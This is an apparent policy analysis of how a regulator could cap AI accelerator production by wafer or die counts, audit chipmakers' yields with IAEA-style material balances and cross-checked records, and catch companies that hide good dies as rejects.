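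Setting the limit for mature yield keeps output at or below the target if the forecast holds, but the factory makes 15% less than the target at first. A regulator who distrusts every forecast can assume a yield of 100%. Dividing the target of 433,000 dies by 60 dies per wafer gives a limit of about 7,220 wafers. Output then can't exceed the target however much yield improves, but it starts at 313,000 dies, 28% below the target. The regulator also needs to know the wafer's real layout, because the same limit would allow up to 484,000 dies if each wafer held 67.

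A fixed schedule starts at the full wafer limit and lowers it along the expected learning curve. For the accelerator launched on a new node, a schedule that held output at the first year's 468,000 sellable dies would allow 10,000 wafers in that year, 9,230 in the second and 9,000 in the third. The maker can plan around these numbers and keeps any extra dies it gets if yield beats the forecast.

The forecast could be badly wrong, though. Plausible inputs give a yield gain anywhere from 1.02 to 1.89. After a cut to 8,500 wafers, output would be 13% below its starting level at the low end and 61% above it at the high end.

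Adjusting the limit to measured yield avoids the need for a forecast, but the limit then lags behind actual yield. A wafer takes about three months to process, so the limit might depend on yields from two quarters earlier. On the new node, output would exceed the target by up to 9% early on and by less than 3% a year later. The regulator also has to decide whether to raise the limit when yield falls. Raising it would compensate a factory for contamination it could have prevented, but leaving it alone would push output below the target.

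A cap on good dies or finished packages doesn't need to account for yield. Packages are easier to count than dies because each is a large product with a serial number. But they are finished months after the wafers are started, and a company could meanwhile stockpile unpackaged dies, which a cap on packages wouldn't cover.

A simple count of packages would also reward makers for putting more dies in each one. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem when they define the size of a data-centre cluster. They score each chip by multiplying its trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second by two and by the number of bits in each input. The H100 scores 15,840, and they express other chips as H100-equivalents, a unit that a production cap could also use.

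### What each rule rewards

Under a plain wafer cap, every extra good die can become another accelerator. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, the 77,000 extra dies in the running example would bring in about $2.4 billion as finished accelerators, before subtracting the cost of memory and packaging.

If the regulator adjusts the limit to measured yield, the same improvement saves only the cost of 1,500 wafers, or about $26 million at Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. TSMC could lose money by raising yield, because it sells wafers and would need other customers for the 1,500 it could no longer use for accelerators.

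This rule also gives companies a reason to under-report yield. Suppose the true yield is 85% and the maker reports 80%. The regulator then allows about 9,030 wafers instead of 8,500. At the reported yield, those wafers would give 433,000 sellable dies, but they actually give 460,000. The maker has recorded the other 27,000 as rejects.

If the regulator multiplies the original 10,000 wafers by the ratio of the first reported yield to the latest one, a company gains by overstating the first yield. Setting the target as a number of dies removes that incentive, so auditors can concentrate on understated yields.

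A regulator could let companies keep part of each yield gain. Taking back half of the 1.18-fold gain would lower the limit to about 9,200 wafers and let output rise to 470,000 dies. It would also roughly halve the reward for under-reporting. Revising a fixed schedule every few years would also preserve some incentive to improve yield, but companies might delay improvements until after each review.

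### The material balance

An auditor can borrow a method from nuclear inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks whether countries have diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. For each site and period, it compares the records with the material actually present:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

When a plant handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, the IAEA expects a small difference between the recorded and measured inventories because measurements are imprecise. The expected standard error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. When a site handles only countable items, the difference should be zero. Wafers and dies are countable, so an auditor can demand an explanation for every missing one.

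The next table follows 10,000 wafers, assuming a line yield of 95%, a die yield of 85%, a packaging yield of 97% and one die per package.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 |
| Wafers scrapped | 500 |
| Candidate dies on the 9,500 finished wafers | 570,000 |
| Dies rejected | 85,500 |
| Dies passed | 484,500 |
| Passed dies left in storage | 14,500 |
| Dies sent to packaging | 470,000 |
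| Packages that fail | 14,100 |
| Packages finished | 455,900 |

The rejected dies, stored dies, failed packages and finished packages add up to the 570,000 candidates. The example assumes the factory is empty at the beginning. A real factory that starts 10,000 wafers a year has about 2,500 in process at any moment, so inspectors have to count unfinished wafers at the start and end of the period.

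The balance still closes if the company records good dies as rejects. For each percentage point by which it understates yield, the company hides 6,000 good dies across 10,000 finished wafers. Once someone removes those dies from the reject pile, they are missing from the accounts, and only an inspector who checks the pile will notice.

Losing 6,000 H100s would be serious for a treaty that limits AI training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which their treaty would ban a training run. At the same efficiency, 6,000 would need two days. Satellites might not find a data centre that held them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might fail below that size.

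### Rejects, stocks and engineering wafers

Inspectors can check the reject pile by retesting a random sample. If the true yield is 85% and the company reports 84%, one reject in 16 is good. A sample of 47 rejects then has a 95% chance of including at least one good die. One good die doesn't prove fraud, because tests sometimes fail working chips. Inspectors would have to compare the share of good dies in the sample with the test's normal error rate.

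A simpler rule is to make the company crush every reject in front of inspectors. Under-reporting its yield would still get it extra wafers, but it would gain nothing, because it would have to report as rejects and crush as many good dies as those wafers provide. Engineers need some rejects to study why they failed, so the rule should let them keep a limited number for a limited time and require them to record each one.

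Companies will also want to keep rejects that they might later sell. Suppose a maker sells only perfect H100s at 0.10 defects per cm² and stores the rest. If it then introduces the version with 132 cores, about 167,000 dies from 10,000 wafers become sellable at once. Stored rejects could be treated like what the IAEA calls "retained waste", which is nuclear material that a plant can't recover for now but keeps in storage, where inspectors continue to monitor it. Crushed rejects could be treated like a "measured discard", which is material that the plant has disposed of in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use. Under a cap on good dies, a stored reject should count when the company takes it out to sell.

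Stocks of good chips can also be large. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 finished H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. An auditor who inferred production from sales would have missed all of them. Inspectors could put stored dies and packages in sealed containers and check the seals instead of recounting the contents.

Factories also run engineering wafers to test new recipes and machines. If these don't count towards the cap, a company could label ordinary production as experiments. A 2% exemption would allow 200 extra wafers, or about 10,000 good H100 dies. But many experiments use normal production wafers, and the company can sell the good dies afterwards. The regulator can therefore count every wafer that carries accelerator dies and exempt only wafers that could never carry them, such as the blank ones used to check that a machine is clean.

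Scrapped wafers need a rule for the same reason. The 500 in the table would give about 25,500 good dies if someone secretly finished them. The factory should break scrapped wafers under observation and record their identification codes.

### Comparing records

A company writes most of its own production records, so auditors need to compare them with records that other companies keep.

| What the company reports | What auditors can compare it with |
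|---|---|
| Wafers started | Suppliers' deliveries of blank wafers, and exposures logged by lithography machines |
| Dies passed and rejected | Test results for each position on each wafer, and retests |
| Dies sent to packaging | The packaging plant's own count on arrival |
| Packages finished | Purchases of memory and substrates, and serial numbers |
| Accelerators sold | Shipping documents, customs records and purchases by data centres |

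Memory is an especially useful check because only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory, and a company that secretly packaged 6,000 H100 dies would need 480,000 GB of it. Exposure counts are also useful. An H100 die nearly fills the lithography field, so each exposure prints one layer of about one candidate die.

Most of these comparisons appear in the literature on verifying AI agreements, though not for the purpose of auditing yield. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, would supplement checks of factory and shipping records with surprise audits and purchase data from cloud companies. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, would also track unfinished chips. Wafers and dies would travel between plants under secure custody, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. According to the proposal, the plants that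 cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the factories that make them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that counting the world's total output of advanced AI chips may be relatively straightforward, since fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relies on the same concentration of production in its case for a chip registry. Verifying how many dies really failed is harder than counting finished chips, and no published plan appears to explain how to do it.

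*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closest, with a design for catching factories that under-report production. Instruments on the machines would measure output, auditors would look for undeclared purchases of materials, and guards would monitor everything leaving the site. The paper presents the design as a demonstration of what is possible, "not a policy suggestion". Its low estimate of inspection costs assumes inspectors can verify output without interrupting production.

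The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring the exits. For thirteen years, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but only vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. Dies are much easier to smuggle. At a wafer's full thickness of about 0.775 mm, 6,000 bare H100 dies would fill less than four litres and weigh about 9 kg, so guards would have to search bags as well as trucks.

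A regulator also needs to know when a company changes a chip's design, because a new design needs a new yield forecast. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the few advanced chipmakers can see much of their customers' designs, and that independent laboratories can take finished chips apart. The paper's aim is to stop chips from improving, but the same checks would reveal a redesign.

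Simple tricks can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a defendant who posed as an assistant from a facility's local law firm during an inspection. It recommends checking company representatives' credentials against a list sent in advance and inspecting serial-number stickers for tampering. It adds that inspectors can confirm that chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

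Nuclear inspectors have used material balances and seals for decades, and chip factories already track wafers and test every die for their own purposes. But nobody appears to have combined these methods to enforce a limit on chip production. The registry, the secure custody of dies and every form of yield adjustment are untested. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans and found fab inspections in only three. They assessed technical feasibility but not commercial objections, which could be the harder problem for a yield audit.

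### Yield as a trade secret

Anyone who knows the price of a wafer and its yield can calculate what a good die costs. At $17,500 per wafer, an H100 die costs about $400 at a 72% yield and $340 at 85%. Customers could use that information to negotiate prices, and rivals to judge how far behind they are.

Chipmakers have resisted sharing data less sensitive than yield data. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Department of Commerce asked companies to answer a voluntary questionnaire on topics such as inventories, order backlogs and delivery times. The Japan Times (2021) reported fears in Taiwan and South Korea that the request would expose trade secrets, and concerns in China that the United States could use TSMC's data to sanction Chinese firms. Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021) quoted TSMC's refusal to hand over "confidential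 client information".

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to compel answers under the Defense Production Act. According to BNN Bloomberg, TSMC and Samsung responded but left out information about individual customers, and Samsung cited its contracts. Auditing a cap on accelerator wafers would require customer information, because the auditor has to know which wafers carry Nvidia's chips.

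Governments have more success getting yield figures when they offer money. Companies that applied for US subsidies under the CHIPS Act had to submit estimated yields in spreadsheets that showed the calculations. *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble*, a Korean news report, suggested that the requirements might discourage some companies from applying. These yields were forecasts, though, and a cap would need audited results.

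A rule based on measured yield can't keep the yield secret from an auditor, who can calculate it from the number of wafers going in and good dies coming out. But the rule can protect much other information. The IAEA lets a country draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors check what crosses the boundary. A similar boundary in a chip factory could let auditors work without seeing recipes or learning which machines cause defects.

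The public needs to know even less. If the regulator announces only that the limit will fall from 10,000 wafers to 8,500, outsiders learn that yield has risen by a factor of 1.18. They can't tell whether it went from 72% to 85% or from 51% to 60%. The auditor could also give the regulator yields in bands of five percentage points, but that would leave the number of good dies uncertain by up to 30,000 per 10,000 wafers.

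Foundries and their customers already face a version of the under-reporting problem. A chip designer pays a foundry to make its chips and worries that the foundry will make extra ones and sell them without permission. Some proposals would lock each chip until the designer supplies a key. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, point out that a foundry could still claim a low yield and ask for more keys than it needs.

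Their solution lets the designer, instead of the foundry, decide which dies pass. Each die generates a secret random number and uses it to scramble its test results, which the foundry sends to the designer. After a second test at the packaging plant, the designer sends a separate key for each good chip. Without its key, a chip doesn't function properly.

A regulator could adapt this system by having an independent body judge the tests and issue the keys. Nvidia, as the designer, couldn't do this because it would benefit from extra accelerators as much as TSMC would. The regulator could then count working accelerators by counting the keys issued, without relying on the foundry's reports.

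The system would need new circuits in every accelerator, and Rahman and colleagues designed it to stop a dishonest foundry, not a government that controls both the foundry and the designer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes sending security chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities, and doing the same with accelerator wafers would be a cheaper check. If two independent sites each tested 1,000 randomly assigned H100 wafers, and dies failed independently, their yields would usually differ by only about 0.2 percentage points by chance. A site that understated its yield by a full point would stand out, unless both sites cheated by the same amount.
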